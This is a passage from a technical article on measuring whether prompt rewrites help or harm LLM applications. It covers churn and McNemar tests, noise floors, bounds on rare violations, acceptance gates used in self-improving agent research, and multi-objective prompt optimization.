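In five of the nine configurations, churn was at least five times the net change. The most extreme case was hearsay with GPT-4o-mini, where the number of correct answers fell by one while 17 of the 49 results changed. With the new prompt, GPT-4o-mini failed on 9 of the 35 questions (26%) it had got right with the old one. Its failure rate with the new prompt on all 49 questions was similar, at 31%, so success with the old prompt was a weak predictor of success with the new one. High churn isn't always bad, though, since all ten changes on PUPA with GPT-4.1 Mini were repairs.

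In the study's 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 points on test questions. The paper reports in some places that 61% of the gain carried over to the test questions and in another that 66% did, but these averages give 66%. A smaller gain on test questions is unsurprising because RFDPO used the validation questions both to guide its edits and, in most runs, to choose the final prompt.

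Passing test questions to the optimizer had a much larger effect. An earlier version of RFDPO raised accuracy on 64 hearsay questions from 68.8% to 73.4% when GPT-5 didn't see them, and to 95.3% when GPT-5 received them as feedback. A company that finds new violations in its test set and gives them to the optimizer to fix will therefore need new test questions.

Mitra and Mahmud also tested whether it helped to tell GPT-5 what its last edit had repaired and broken. On the hearsay task with GPT-4o-mini, they ran the second and third rounds five times with this feedback and five times without it. An average of 3.1 of the 25 training questions changed result per round with the feedback, compared with 5.2 without it. The net gains were about the same, at 0.3 and 0.2 questions per round. Test accuracy ended 5.3 points below the seed prompt's with the feedback and 5.7 points below without it.

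The lower churn had a p-value of 0.024, but it was one of eight comparisons, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The version with feedback also gave GPT-5 extra instructions, including one not to change wording that the evidence didn't implicate. That instruction alone could have reduced churn.

### Testing whether the gain is luck

When many results change, a few more repairs than new violations can easily occur by chance. The exact McNemar test, a form of the sign test, looks only at the questions whose result changed. If the new prompt is neither better nor worse, each change is equally likely to be a repair or a new violation, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the probability that $R+G$ tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts. When $R$ and $G$ differ, it is

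$$p=\frac{2}{2^{R+G}}\sum_{k=0}^{\min(R,G)}\binom{R+G}{k}.$$

When they are equal, $p$ is 1.

On IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini had 12 repairs and 2 new violations. Fourteen coin tosses have 16,384 possible sequences, of which 1 + 14 + 91 = 106 contain at most two new violations. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits the other way gives a $p$ of 212/16,384, or about 0.013. On the hearsay task, the same model had 7 repairs and 6 new violations. Thirteen tosses can't split more evenly than that, so $p$ is 1 and the one-question gain is no evidence of improvement.

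Of the nine configurations, only this IFBench result and PUPA with GPT-4.1 Mini ($p=0.002$) have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. MMLU with GPT-4o-mini had the most repairs, 31, but it also had 23 new violations, so its $p$ is about 0.34. Running nine tests also calls for a stricter threshold, about 0.006 by the simplest correction, and only the PUPA result meets it. The other prompts may still be real improvements that the test sets were too small to confirm.

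The same net gain is less convincing when more questions change outcome. A net gain of 10 questions has a p-value of 0.002 with 10 repairs and no new violations, 0.013 with 12 and 2, and about 0.20 with 30 and 20.

The test also needs a minimum number of changed questions to reach significance. With five, $p$ cannot fall below 0.0625, even if all five are new violations. The four new refusal errors in the support company's table give $p = 0.125$, but they are still worth reading, since four replies take only a few minutes to read and may reveal the cause.

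Comparing results question by question usually gives a more precise estimate than comparing two averages, because some questions are hard under any prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with two models that each solve about half of 164 programming problems. Without matching the results by problem, the models must differ by 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05. Matching them lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

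### The noise floor

Some results change even when the prompt stays the same, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always choose the most probable token, reduces this variation but often doesn't remove it. A developer can measure the remaining variation, called the noise floor, by running the old prompt twice and counting repairs and new violations between the two runs.

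If a reply to question $i$ meets the requirement with probability $\pi_i$ on each run, the expected number of new violations between two runs of the same prompt is

$$\sum_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i),$$

and the expected number of repairs is the same. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, the assistant always gets 170 right, always gets 20 wrong and gets 10 right half the time. Running the same prompt again will produce 2.5 new violations and 2.5 repairs on average. The net change averages zero, so noise alone doesn't favor either side in the McNemar test. But someone who counted only the new violations would blame the prompt for damage it didn't cause.

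Even a low noise floor can matter. When Han and Kim retested the seed prompt as if it were a candidate, it had a net loss of one or two items in three HotpotQA runs. Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged IFBench prompt twice with GPT-4o-mini, and one of 42 results changed. Ten changed with their optimized prompt for the same model, which started from a different seed, so noise probably explains only a small part of that churn. They don't report a noise floor for the hearsay task, where churn was highest.

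The noise floor can be much higher for some questions than for others. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports repeated runs on problems that each had a valid version and a flawed version that the model should reject. In one family of 18 problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of the flawed versions in the first run and 8 in the second. Although the totals differed by only one, 7 of the 18 verdicts changed between runs, while no verdicts changed on the valid versions. A company therefore needs a separate noise floor for each requirement, measured on the questions it uses to compare prompts.

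Repeated runs also help show whether a particular new violation is real. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single replies from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 runs of the same request. A single run agreed with that majority 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs agreed 95% of the time. Many changes are clear-cut, though. Ma and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and found that 63.8% of the new errors after model updates were on questions where all 20 answers agreed.

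### Violations too rare to count

A count of zero new violations can also mislead if the violation is rare. Suppose the support assistant reveals another customer's private data in a fraction $v$ of its replies. The probability that $n$ independent replies contain no leak is $(1-v)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$v_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

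| Replies tested, with no violations | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A test of 150 replies with no leaks is still consistent with a true leak rate of about 2%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies with no leaks. Comparing two prompts has the same problem. If a rewrite raises the leak rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, a test of 150 replies under the new prompt still has a 47% chance of containing no leaks. At 100,000 replies a month, that change would mean about 400 more leaks each month.

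Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test should change someone's mind. Suppose a company tests whether a change has halved the rate of harmful replies and finds no harmful replies in 520 attempts. If the old rate was 1%, this result multiplies the odds that the rate was halved by about 14. If the old rate was 0.1%, it multiplies them by only 1.3. A test that gives strong evidence about a common failure can therefore give almost none about a rare one.

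Besides adding questions, the support company can write ones that are more likely to expose a failure. Kaur considers a test that produces a harmful reply 90% of the time if the system is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe. One attempt without a harmful reply is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts when the company is trying to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The company could, for example, write questions whose fetched passages contain a customer's phone number. The share of replies that leaked the number would not estimate the rate on the live website, but it would help show whether a new prompt had made the assistant more likely to leak such details.

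Kaur's calculations and the table assume that the attempts are roughly independent. Asking 100 questions 30 times each produces 3,000 replies but tests only 100 situations in which a leak might occur.

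## Acceptance checks with several criteria

Once a company has counted the repairs and new violations, it still has to decide whether the candidate may replace the current prompt. An acceptance check, or gate, is a rule for making this decision the same way every time. The usual form requires a clear gain on the target metric and limits the loss on everything else:

$$T(q)-T(p)>\delta\quad\text{and}\quad S_j(q)-S_j(p)\ge-\varepsilon_j\ \text{ for every other criterion } j$$

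Here $p$ is the current prompt, $q$ the candidate, $T$ the target metric and $S_j$ the score on criterion $j$. The margin $\delta$ prevents a trivial gain from triggering a change, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the permitted loss on criterion $j$. A company can also set an absolute floor, such as 95% valid JSON, which applies regardless of the current prompt's score.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) adds a set of mandatory checks, such as limits on which tools an agent may use. A candidate that fails any of these checks is rejected, however high its scores. Lonkar also requires developers to set the margins before they see any results, because a developer who has seen the results can usually find a margin that lets a preferred candidate pass.

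### Four ways to set the limits

Suppose the support company scores three candidates on 400 questions:

| Prompt | Correct answer | Valid JSON | Supported citation | Right decision on refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80.0% | 99.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| A | 86.0% | 96.0% | 91.0% | 97.5% |
| B | 84.0% | 98.75% | 89.5% | 97.0% |
| C | 82.5% | 99.25% | 90.5% | 97.0% |

The first three rules below require an observed gain of at least 2 points in correct answers. For each criterion separately, the fourth requires 95% confidence that correctness has risen and that no other score has fallen by more than 3 points.

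| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floors of 95% for JSON, 85% for citations and 95% for refusals | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No observed loss | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Observed loss of at most 1 point | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Confidence bounds | Fail | Pass | Fail |

If the company adopts the most accurate candidate that passes, it will choose A under the floors, C under the rule against any loss, and B under the other two.

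Floors suit requirements with a known minimum, but they allow a good prompt to get worse. Candidate A would produce four times as many broken replies as the current prompt, or about 3,000 more in every 100,000. The rule against any observed loss is too strict, since it rejects B because of one more invalid reply and two more unsupported citations out of 400.

The confidence rule takes chance into account. With $R$ repairs and $G$ new violations among $n$ questions, an approximate lower bound on the true change is

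$$\frac{R-G}{n}-1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{R+G}}{n}.$$

If B has 34 repairs and 18 new violations in correctness, its gain of 4 points has a lower bound of 1.0. If C has 28 repairs and 18 new violations, its gain of 2.5 points has a lower bound of −0.3, so C may not be an improvement. For B's citations, 12 repairs and 14 new violations give a lower bound of −2.6 points, which is within the limit of 3. The company would need about 1,800 questions to show with the same confidence that citations had fallen by less than 1 point, even if it observed no loss.

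Lonkar uses a more cautious bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the differences in score are independent and lie between −1 and 1. With 400 questions, this bound subtracts 12.2 points from the observed change, compared with 2.1 points for B's citations in the formula above. The method also adds an allowance for the judge's errors, which evaluators re-estimate for each candidate. Lonkar tested the framework in a simulation, not on a real agent.

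Relative limits also allow permitted losses to add up. Ten updates that each lower citation support by 1 point could together reduce it from 90% to 80%. Lonkar therefore compares an update's score on the target metric with the current version's, but its scores on the protected criteria with those of a fixed older version. Replacing that older version requires a separate test, and the losses permitted at each replacement count toward a running total.

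### What strictness costs

Suppose the company tests a candidate prompt on 150 questions, and chance alone produces an average of 3 new violations and 3 repairs for each requirement. If both counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare independent events, they are equal about 17% of the time. New violations outnumber repairs in half of the remaining cases. A candidate that is really no worse than the current prompt therefore has a 58.3% chance of showing no net loss on one requirement. Its chance of passing four independent checks is $0.583^4$, or about 12%.

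The next table compares this rule with two others. For a true loss of 2 points on 150 questions, the calculation assumes an average of 6 new violations and 3 repairs. The last row has four times as many questions, so all these averages are four times as large.

| Rule | No-worse candidate passes all four checks | Candidate with a true 2-point loss on one requirement passes that check |
|---|---|---|
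| 150 questions, no net violations | 12% | 20% |
| 150 questions, up to 3 net violations | 74% | 57% |
| 600 questions, up to 6 net violations | 68% | 18% |

Allowing 3 net violations accepts most of the good candidates but also more than half of those with a 2-point loss. No limit avoids this problem with 150 questions. With 600 questions, the company can allow a loss of 1 point and keep both error rates fairly low. The permitted loss has to be smaller than the loss the company wants to catch, because a candidate whose true loss equals the limit passes about half the time, however many questions there are.

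The 12% figure assumes the four requirements vary independently. They may not, since a reply cut off before its JSON object fails several checks at once. If all four always rose and fell together, the candidate would pass 58% of the time.

### GRASP: net fixes and a limit on breaks

Developers of self-improving agents have tested several acceptance rules. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes itself short instructions, called skills. A model proposes up to four changes at a time, each of which adds, edits or removes one skill.

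GRASP tests every proposal on a "probe" of 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half of which it had passed. It first runs the current skills again, because some results will have changed since. Let $F_0$ be the number of earlier failures that now pass and $R_0$ the number of earlier passes that now fail. With $F$ and $R$ as the same counts under the proposal, GRASP accepts only if

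$$(F-F_0)-(R-R_0)>0\quad\text{and}\quad R\le R_0.$$

Suppose the current skills pass 2 of the earlier failures and fail 1 of the earlier passes. A proposal that passes 6 and fails 1 has a net gain of 4 over the current skills, and GRASP can accept it. Another that passes 9 and fails 2 has a net gain of 6, but GRASP rejects it because it fails one more task than allowed. If several proposals qualify, GRASP chooses the one with the largest net gain.

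On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in a simulated hospital records system, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b completed 40.6% of the test tasks without skills and 88.8% with GRASP. Moll and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

| Version | Test tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full GRASP | 88.8% |
| No limit on breaks | 81.8% |
| Probe contains only earlier failures | 80.2% |
| Probe results ignored, a model chooses | 70.8% |
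| Probe results ignored, random choice | 67.2% |
| No gate, four proposals | 63.5% |
| No gate, one proposal | 40.1% |

Most of the benefit came from using the probe results. Running the probes and ignoring their results gave about the same accuracy as having no gate, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain. The limit on breaks added 7 points, but this figure is less certain because Moll and colleagues trained each reduced version only three times and the test had 64 tasks.

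GRASP accepted 16% of proposals and made a change after 64% of batches. Testing on the probe took 411 of its 534 model calls per batch. Even so, a probe with only 18 tasks that passed earlier can miss real damage. If a change breaks 5% of the tasks that used to work, there is a 40% chance that it breaks none of those 18.

Moll and colleagues also added the gate to five other methods of self-improvement. With one proposal at a time, all five improved by 1.6 to 15.0 points on familiar types of task, but none improved on types held out from training. The gate can confirm that a change helps on tasks like those in the probe, but it cannot make the change useful on other tasks.

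### Self-Harness and HERO

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, use a simpler rule for a model that edits its own harness, the software and instructions around it. They divide the tasks into a "held-in" set, whose failures the model can study, and a "held-out" set, which only the gate uses. Let $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ho}}$ be the changes in the number of tasks passed. The gate accepts an edit if

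$$\Delta_{\text{in}}\ge0,\quad \Delta_{\text{ho}}\ge0\quad\text{and}\quad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}},\Delta_{\text{ho}})>0.$$

An edit that gains five tasks on one set and loses one on the other therefore fails. But the rule depends only on totals, so an edit could break five held-out tasks and fix five others without affecting the decision.

An edit with no real effect also has a good chance of passing. If each set's total rises by chance 40% of the time, falls 40% of the time and stays the same 20% of the time, neither total falls in 36% of cases. Subtracting the 4% in which neither total changes leaves a 32% chance of acceptance. Zhang and colleagues repeat each test to make accepting such edits less likely. They merge edits that pass into the next version, although edits that work separately may interfere with each other.

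The final harness did better than the first on both held-in and held-out tasks in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. With MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the pass rate rose from 43.0% to 50.0% on held-in tasks and from 40.5% to 61.9% on held-out tasks. The held-out gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the gate used the held-out tasks to choose the edits. Comparing the first harness with the last also doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

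*HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026), a method for improving prompts that generate database queries and Python programs, runs the current prompt and each candidate on the same examples. Each example counts as +1 if the candidate fixes it, −1 if the candidate breaks it and 0 if nothing changes. The best candidate replaces the current prompt only if its average is above 0.01, which means more than one net fix per 100 examples.

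All four candidates in a round start with the same 50 examples, and HERO then uses up to two more batches of 50 to test the leading or most uncertain ones. Uncertainty affects which candidates get more testing, but the final decision uses only the estimated gain. On 50 equally weighted examples, a single net fix is already a gain of 0.02. If chance produced an average of 3 fixes and 3 breaks, a useless candidate would have at least one net fix about 42% of the time.

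Lu and colleagues track the ratio of fixes to breaks across all accepted updates. On BIRD-SQL, a set of database questions, HERO's ratio was about 3.0, compared with 2.0 for MIPROv2 and 1.5 for GEPA. Across four benchmarks, HERO's prompts produced a correct program on the first attempt 7.6 points more often than the initial prompts.

The feedback given to the rewriting model probably explains part of this. When the model was given only failed programs, rather than both failed and successful ones, the average ratio fell from 2.10 to 1.81, although it rose slightly on one benchmark. Removing all example programs lowered accuracy on BIRD-SQL by 4.4 points. Lu and colleagues also varied the number of candidates and rounds, but these tests don't isolate the effect of the 0.01 margin.

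GRASP, Self-Harness and HERO all evaluate changes by whether the agent or program succeeds at its task. For the support assistant, such a check would protect answers that were already correct, but not citations or refusals that the correctness score doesn't cover. The company would have to apply the check to each requirement separately, perhaps with a stricter limit on new failures for private data than for citations.

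### Weighing breaks more heavily than fixes

A customer who used to get a correct answer may be more upset by a new error than another customer is pleased by a repair. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, therefore count each break as $\lambda$ fixes, where $\lambda$ is at least 1. Their gate accepts an edit only if it meets three conditions:

- The number of fixes is greater than $\lambda$ times the number of breaks.
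- A statistical test finds that the weighted gain is unlikely to be luck.
- The edit breaks no more than a fixed share of the items that used to work.

With $\lambda=1$, the test is a one-sided version of McNemar's. Five fixes and three breaks give a p-value of 0.36, while eight fixes and no breaks give 0.004. With $\lambda=2$, the test checks whether fixes make up more than two-thirds of the changes. Eight fixes and no breaks then give a p-value of $(2/3)^8$, or 0.039, but five fixes and no breaks no longer meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

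Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with a gate that accepts any rise in the average score, using the same optimizer for both. Accepted edits broke a smaller share of working items with SAGE in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the same share in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMath, a set of mathematics problems, the share fell from 36.5% to 0%. SAGE's rule limits breaks directly, so a reduction is expected, and a gate that accepted nothing would also break 0%. SAGE also had the highest final score in all 20 combinations, which is stronger evidence in its favor.

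Wrong acceptances also become more likely with repeated attempts. Suppose an optimizer submits ten candidates, each with a true 2-point loss on one requirement. If each has a 20% chance of passing the check for that requirement and the results are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pass.

One remedy is to spread a fixed risk of error over all future proposed edits, as *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) does. If the total is 5%, for example, the first edit could use 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, but later edits need stronger and stronger evidence.

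*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) instead limits the proportion of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss. In its tests, 45.59% of the updates accepted by a gate that took any update with a higher validation score were inferior, compared with 2.78% for the proposed method. The method also achieved higher final scores than other statistical gates, some of which may have been so strict that they rejected useful updates along with harmful ones.

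### Guarantees for a fixed list of prompts

Once the search is over and the company has a fixed list of prompts, it can test which ones meet its requirements at a stated level of confidence. *Learn then Test* (2021) provides a general method that treats each prompt as unacceptable until the data show otherwise.

Suppose a company allows at most 10% of replies to contain an unsupported citation and wants 90% confidence in its decision. It tests 20 prompts on the same 500 new questions. For each prompt, it calculates the p-value of seeing so few violations if the true rate were exactly 10%. The simplest correction for testing 20 prompts is to require a p-value of at most 0.10/20, or 0.005. A prompt then qualifies only if its observed violation rate is about 6.5% or lower. If the company tested only one prompt, the cutoff would be about 8%.

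With at least 90% probability, every prompt that qualifies really meets the limit. The company may then choose the most accurate of them. If there are several requirements, it can use each prompt's largest p-value across them, so a prompt qualifies only if the evidence is strong enough on every requirement. The company may find that no prompt qualifies. The current prompt has no special status in this method, so keeping it by default doesn't make it acceptable.

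*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines the risk in this method as the average loss over new examples. An average can hide very poor results for a minority. For example, two prompts can both average a rating of 0.9 when one satisfies every customer fairly well and the other delights 90% of customers but fails the rest completely.

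*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by calculating upper bounds on other measures of risk, including the quality of the worst responses and differences in quality between users. The company could then require a minimum standard for the worst-served tenth of customers before it looks at the average.

The basic versions of both methods assume the test questions are independent and come from the same source as future questions. They also require the company to fix the list of prompts before seeing the results, so if it rewrites a prompt in response to the results, it must test the new prompt on new questions. Zollo and colleagues extend their bounds to cover some changes in the questions. Neither method requires a good task model or a particular pattern of errors, but the guarantee covers only the loss the company chose to measure.

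### Two simple gates in a preregistered test

Han and Kim added two gates to their experiment on unscored requirements. They decided in advance that a gate would count as successful only if it cut new violations by at least half and lowered accuracy by no more than 1 point. Neither gate met this standard on the question-answering tasks.

The first was a selection gate that ran after an ordinary search. It retested the top three candidates from each run and accepted only those with no net regression on any unscored requirement. If none passed, it kept the seed prompt.

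On HotpotQA, the gate rejected all 21 optimized candidates. This eliminated the violations along with all of the gain in accuracy. Exact match was 18.7%, compared with 40.6% to 53.6% without the gate. The rejections were reasonable under the 200-token cap, but the same kind of prompt worked well with a higher cap. A company that looked only at the gate's results would have discarded a useful prompt instead of raising the cap.

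The gate was harder to justify on SQuAD 2.0, where optimization hadn't caused a substantial regression. It returned the seed prompt in four of nine runs, and exact match averaged 49.7% to 61.2% with the gate, depending on the optimizer, compared with 72.0% to 78.0% without it. With only 150 to 200 validation items, the gate could reject a candidate over a single changed result, and noise alone made the seed prompt fail the rule in three HotpotQA runs.

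The second gate worked inside the search. A reply that broke any applicable requirement scored zero, and the rewriting model received a description of the violation. The results on HotpotQA with the 200-token cap were:

| | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, no gate | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match, gate | 47.4% | 18.6% | 37.7% |
| Strictly valid JSON, no gate | 19.2% | 32.7% | 63.6% |
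| Strictly valid JSON, gate | 73.7% | 9.5% | 78.4% |

For GEPA and TextGrad, the gate reduced new violations by 28% to 69%, depending on the requirement, but lowered exact match by 6 and 14 points. The token cap explains at most part of this loss, since with a cap of 1,024 tokens, exact match for GEPA was still 54.9% with the gate and 62.2% without it. With prompts from the gated search, the model wrote out its reasoning before the JSON less often, which may explain the difference.

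MIPROv2 returned the seed prompt in all six of its gated question-answering runs. The seed's usual code fence broke the strict format rule, so the seed scored close to zero under the gate and should have been easy to beat. Han and Kim did not find out why MIPROv2 adopted none of its candidates, but they ruled out missing feedback as the cause.

A company can avoid part of this problem by running its current prompt through the gate before starting a search. If the prompt fails most of the time, either it needs fixing first or the check is stricter than the product requires. Here, removing code fences before checking the JSON would have made the starting score more sensible.

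One TextGrad run nearly succeeded. The gate removed more than 90% of new violations and exact match rose by 1.7 points, but the lower confidence bound was −1.3 points, exceeding the permitted loss of 1 point. Han and Kim describe both gates as "simple reference designs" and say that the gates' failure reveals little about optimizers built to handle several objectives or constraints.

### What a gate cannot catch

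Acceptance checks cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. Suppose a rewritten prompt makes the support assistant answer Spanish-speaking customers in English. Its replies could still be correct, valid, well cited and safe, and so pass all four checks. Lonkar recommends releasing an accepted change to a small share of users first, which gives the company a chance to notice such problems. But restoring the old prompt will not undo refunds an agent has already issued or messages it has already sent.

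A faulty judge can also make a strict limit much looser than it looks. With GPT-5 mini's error rates in Ji's tests on retrieved passages, a true 10-point fall in supported answers would appear as a 2.8-point fall and pass a 3-point limit. Testing more questions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

Even an accurate gate becomes less reliable, like any held-out set, if its results guide the next rewrite. Lonkar recommends recording which candidates the company has tested on which questions, and whether the program that writes candidates received any of the results. If it did, the revised candidate needs to be tested on new questions or with a method designed for reused ones.

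## Searching for prompts on several criteria at once

An acceptance check can reject a bad candidate, but it can't make the optimizer write a better one. The alternative is to score candidates on every criterion during the search. The developer then has to decide how to use those scores to choose which prompts to keep.

### Composite scores

The simplest method combines the scores into one number. Mitra and Mahmud did this for PUPA, the benchmark in which a task model removes personal details from a request before an outside model answers it. Each result has a quality score and a leakage score, and it counts as correct if

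$$\frac{\text{quality}+1-\text{leakage}}{2}\ge 0.7.$$

This is the same as requiring quality to exceed leakage by at least 0.4. An answer of full quality therefore passes with a leakage of 0.6. If leakage is the share of the user's personal details that reach the outside model, three details out of five can leak. An answer with a quality of only 0.4 also passes if nothing leaks. Optimization raised GPT-4.1 Mini's pass rate on PUPA, but the pass rate alone doesn't show whether answers improved, leakage fell or both.

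In an average, higher quality offsets leakage at a fixed rate. Different weights change the rate, but a high enough quality score can still offset some leakage. The next table scores four invented results in four ways. The product is quality × (1 − leakage), the minimum is the lower of quality and 1 − leakage, and the last column marks any result with leakage above 0.1 as rejected.

| Quality | Leakage | Average | Product | Minimum | Hard limit on leakage |
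|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Rejected |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | Rejected |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With a pass mark of 0.7, the first result fails under both the product and the minimum, but a full-quality answer with a leakage of 0.3 still passes under both.

Multiplying the two scores penalizes very lopsided results, because the product falls to zero if either score does. But a gain in one score can still offset a proportional loss in the other. For the support assistant, a rise in correct answers from 80% to 82.5% would exactly offset a drop in valid JSON from 99% to 96%.

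The minimum depends only on the weakest score. If 80% of answers are correct, the share of valid JSON outputs could fall from 99% to 81% without changing the minimum. The scores also have to be comparable, and 80% may be excellent for correctness but unacceptable for JSON validity.

Only the hard limit prevents higher quality from making up for leakage. But if the limit applies to average leakage, a prompt could meet it even if one reply in ten leaks everything. A hard limit can also leave the optimizer without guidance if every candidate breaks it, as in Han and Kim's gated search, where even the seed prompt scored close to zero.

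### Pareto dominance

A developer who doesn't want to fix a price in advance can keep several prompts with different strengths and choose later. The usual choice is the Pareto set, the prompts that no other prompt dominates. One prompt dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose the support company has four candidates:

| Prompt | Correct answer | Supported citation |
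|---|---|---|
| W | 90% | 80% |
| X | 84% | 85% |
| Y | 80% | 94% |
| Z | 82% | 84% |

X dominates Z because it is better on both criteria. No other prompt dominates another, so the Pareto set is W, X and Y.

A weighted sum would never choose X. If correctness has weight $w$ and citations have weight $1-w$, the totals in percentage points are $80+10w$ for W, $85-w$ for X and $94-14w$ for Y. Y has the highest total when $w$ is below about 0.58, and W does when $w$ is above that. Yet X is the only prompt that reaches 83% on both criteria, which may be what the company needs. *Pareto Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) criticizes weighted sums for neglecting parts of the Pareto set in this way.

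They have a similar objection to hypervolume, a common measure of how good a whole set of prompts is. With two criteria, hypervolume is the area covered by rectangles that stretch from a reference point to each prompt's scores. Removing X would reduce this area by only 0.2% if the reference point is 0% on both criteria, but by 12% if it is 75% on both. In a search that rewards hypervolume, a prompt's value can therefore depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of reference point.

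The Pareto set narrows the options but doesn't identify a single best candidate. It grows quickly with the number of criteria. If the scores were unrelated, about 4 of 20 candidates would be in the set with two criteria, and about 11 with four.

### Three ways to search for the set

Many multi-objective prompt optimizers use NSGA-II, a general evolutionary algorithm. A language model combines and rewrites existing prompts to produce new ones. The program then sorts all the prompts into groups. The first group contains the non-dominated prompts, the second contains those that would be non-dominated if the first group were removed, and so on. The program fills the next generation from these groups in order. If a whole group doesn't fit, it favors the prompts in that group whose scores are farthest from their neighbors', to preserve a range of trade-offs.

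*MOPO* (2025) uses this approach for text meant to express emotions, and takes its scores from three emotion classifiers. Compared with optimizing for one objective at a time, it gained up to 15 percentage points across the objectives and lost only 1 to 2 points on any single one. *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization of Large Language Model Prompts for Balancing Sentiments* (2024) searched for prompts that produce stories with conflicting emotions, such as joy and sadness.

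Zhao and colleagues' ParetoPrompt trains a small network attached to a language model that writes prompts. At each step, the language model writes two prompts for the same input, and the task model responds to both. If one response dominates the other, training makes the prompt that produced it more likely. If neither dominates, training only keeps the two prompts' relative likelihood from changing much, so the language model continues to write prompts that make different trade-offs.

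This procedure uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling a judge's ratings would make no difference. That helps because the gap between a 6 and a 7 rarely has a fixed meaning. But a tiny improvement on both criteria counts as much as a huge one. Zhao and colleagues report results better than or comparable to those of methods that use sums, products or hypervolume. They warn that the method can become inefficient with many criteria, because fewer pairs have a clear winner. If the scores were unrelated, one prompt would beat the other on every criterion in half of pairs with two criteria, but in only one pair in eight with four.

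Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *MO-CAPO*, balance accuracy against the cost of running a prompt, measured as

$$\text{cost}=w_{\text{in}}\times\text{input tokens}+w_{\text{out}}\times\text{output tokens},$$

where the weights are prices. At their average prices for Mistral-3.2-24B, $0.08 and $0.32 per million tokens, a prompt that uses 500 input and 100 output tokens per call costs $72 per million calls.

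Testing every candidate on all 300 development examples would use up the budget quickly, so MO-CAPO starts with a small block. It compares the new prompt with the member of the current Pareto set whose scores on the same examples are most similar. If that member dominates the new prompt, testing stops. Otherwise, MO-CAPO tests the new prompt on more blocks until it has covered all the blocks on which all current members have been tested. The prompt then joins the set if no member dominates it. Prompts that fail can still be used in later rewrites.

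MO-CAPO did better than an NSGA-II baseline in 8 of 12 combinations of model and task. The measure used for this comparison chooses prompts on development data for many different preferences, then scores them on test data. MO-CAPO's most accurate prompts were about as accurate as those from optimizers for accuracy alone, including GEPA. The differences were not statistically significant, but a small loss could easily go undetected in 12 combinations with three runs each.

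The same study shows that a property can get worse when the search ignores it. When Büssing and colleagues gave input tokens no weight, input length more than doubled on mathematics problems and more than tripled on a task about telling opinions from facts. When they gave output tokens no weight, replies stayed about the same length on the mathematics problems and grew by around 40% on average on the other task, though the runs varied too much for that figure to be reliable. They point out that an optimizer controls prompt length directly but reply length only indirectly.

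### Safety is rarely one of the criteria

Most of this research concerns cost, length or style. Several of the earlier optimizers reviewed in *MO-CAPO* include prompt length or emotional tone as criteria, and Sinha and colleagues' optimizer is the main example that includes security. *MOPrompt* (Câmara, Luz and colleagues, 2025), for instance, searched for short, accurate prompts for classifying movie reviews in Portuguese. It found an 11-token prompt that matched the 97% accuracy of the best single-objective prompt, which had 16 tokens. That is a 31% reduction, but it saves only five tokens per review, and the whole experiment used the same 100 reviews.

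Some recent methods include safety as a criterion. *MAGE* scores prompts on safety as well as accuracy and length. When each round had three candidates, their accuracy varied too little for the Pareto comparison to be useful, but five were enough. *MoMHa* (2026) searches for whole harnesses that are accurate and safe and use few tokens. It tests them in 17 domains, three of which measure safety with requests whose harmfulness depends on who is asking. The methods it was compared with averaged between 0.57 and 0.75 on safety, so the choice of harness made a considerable difference.

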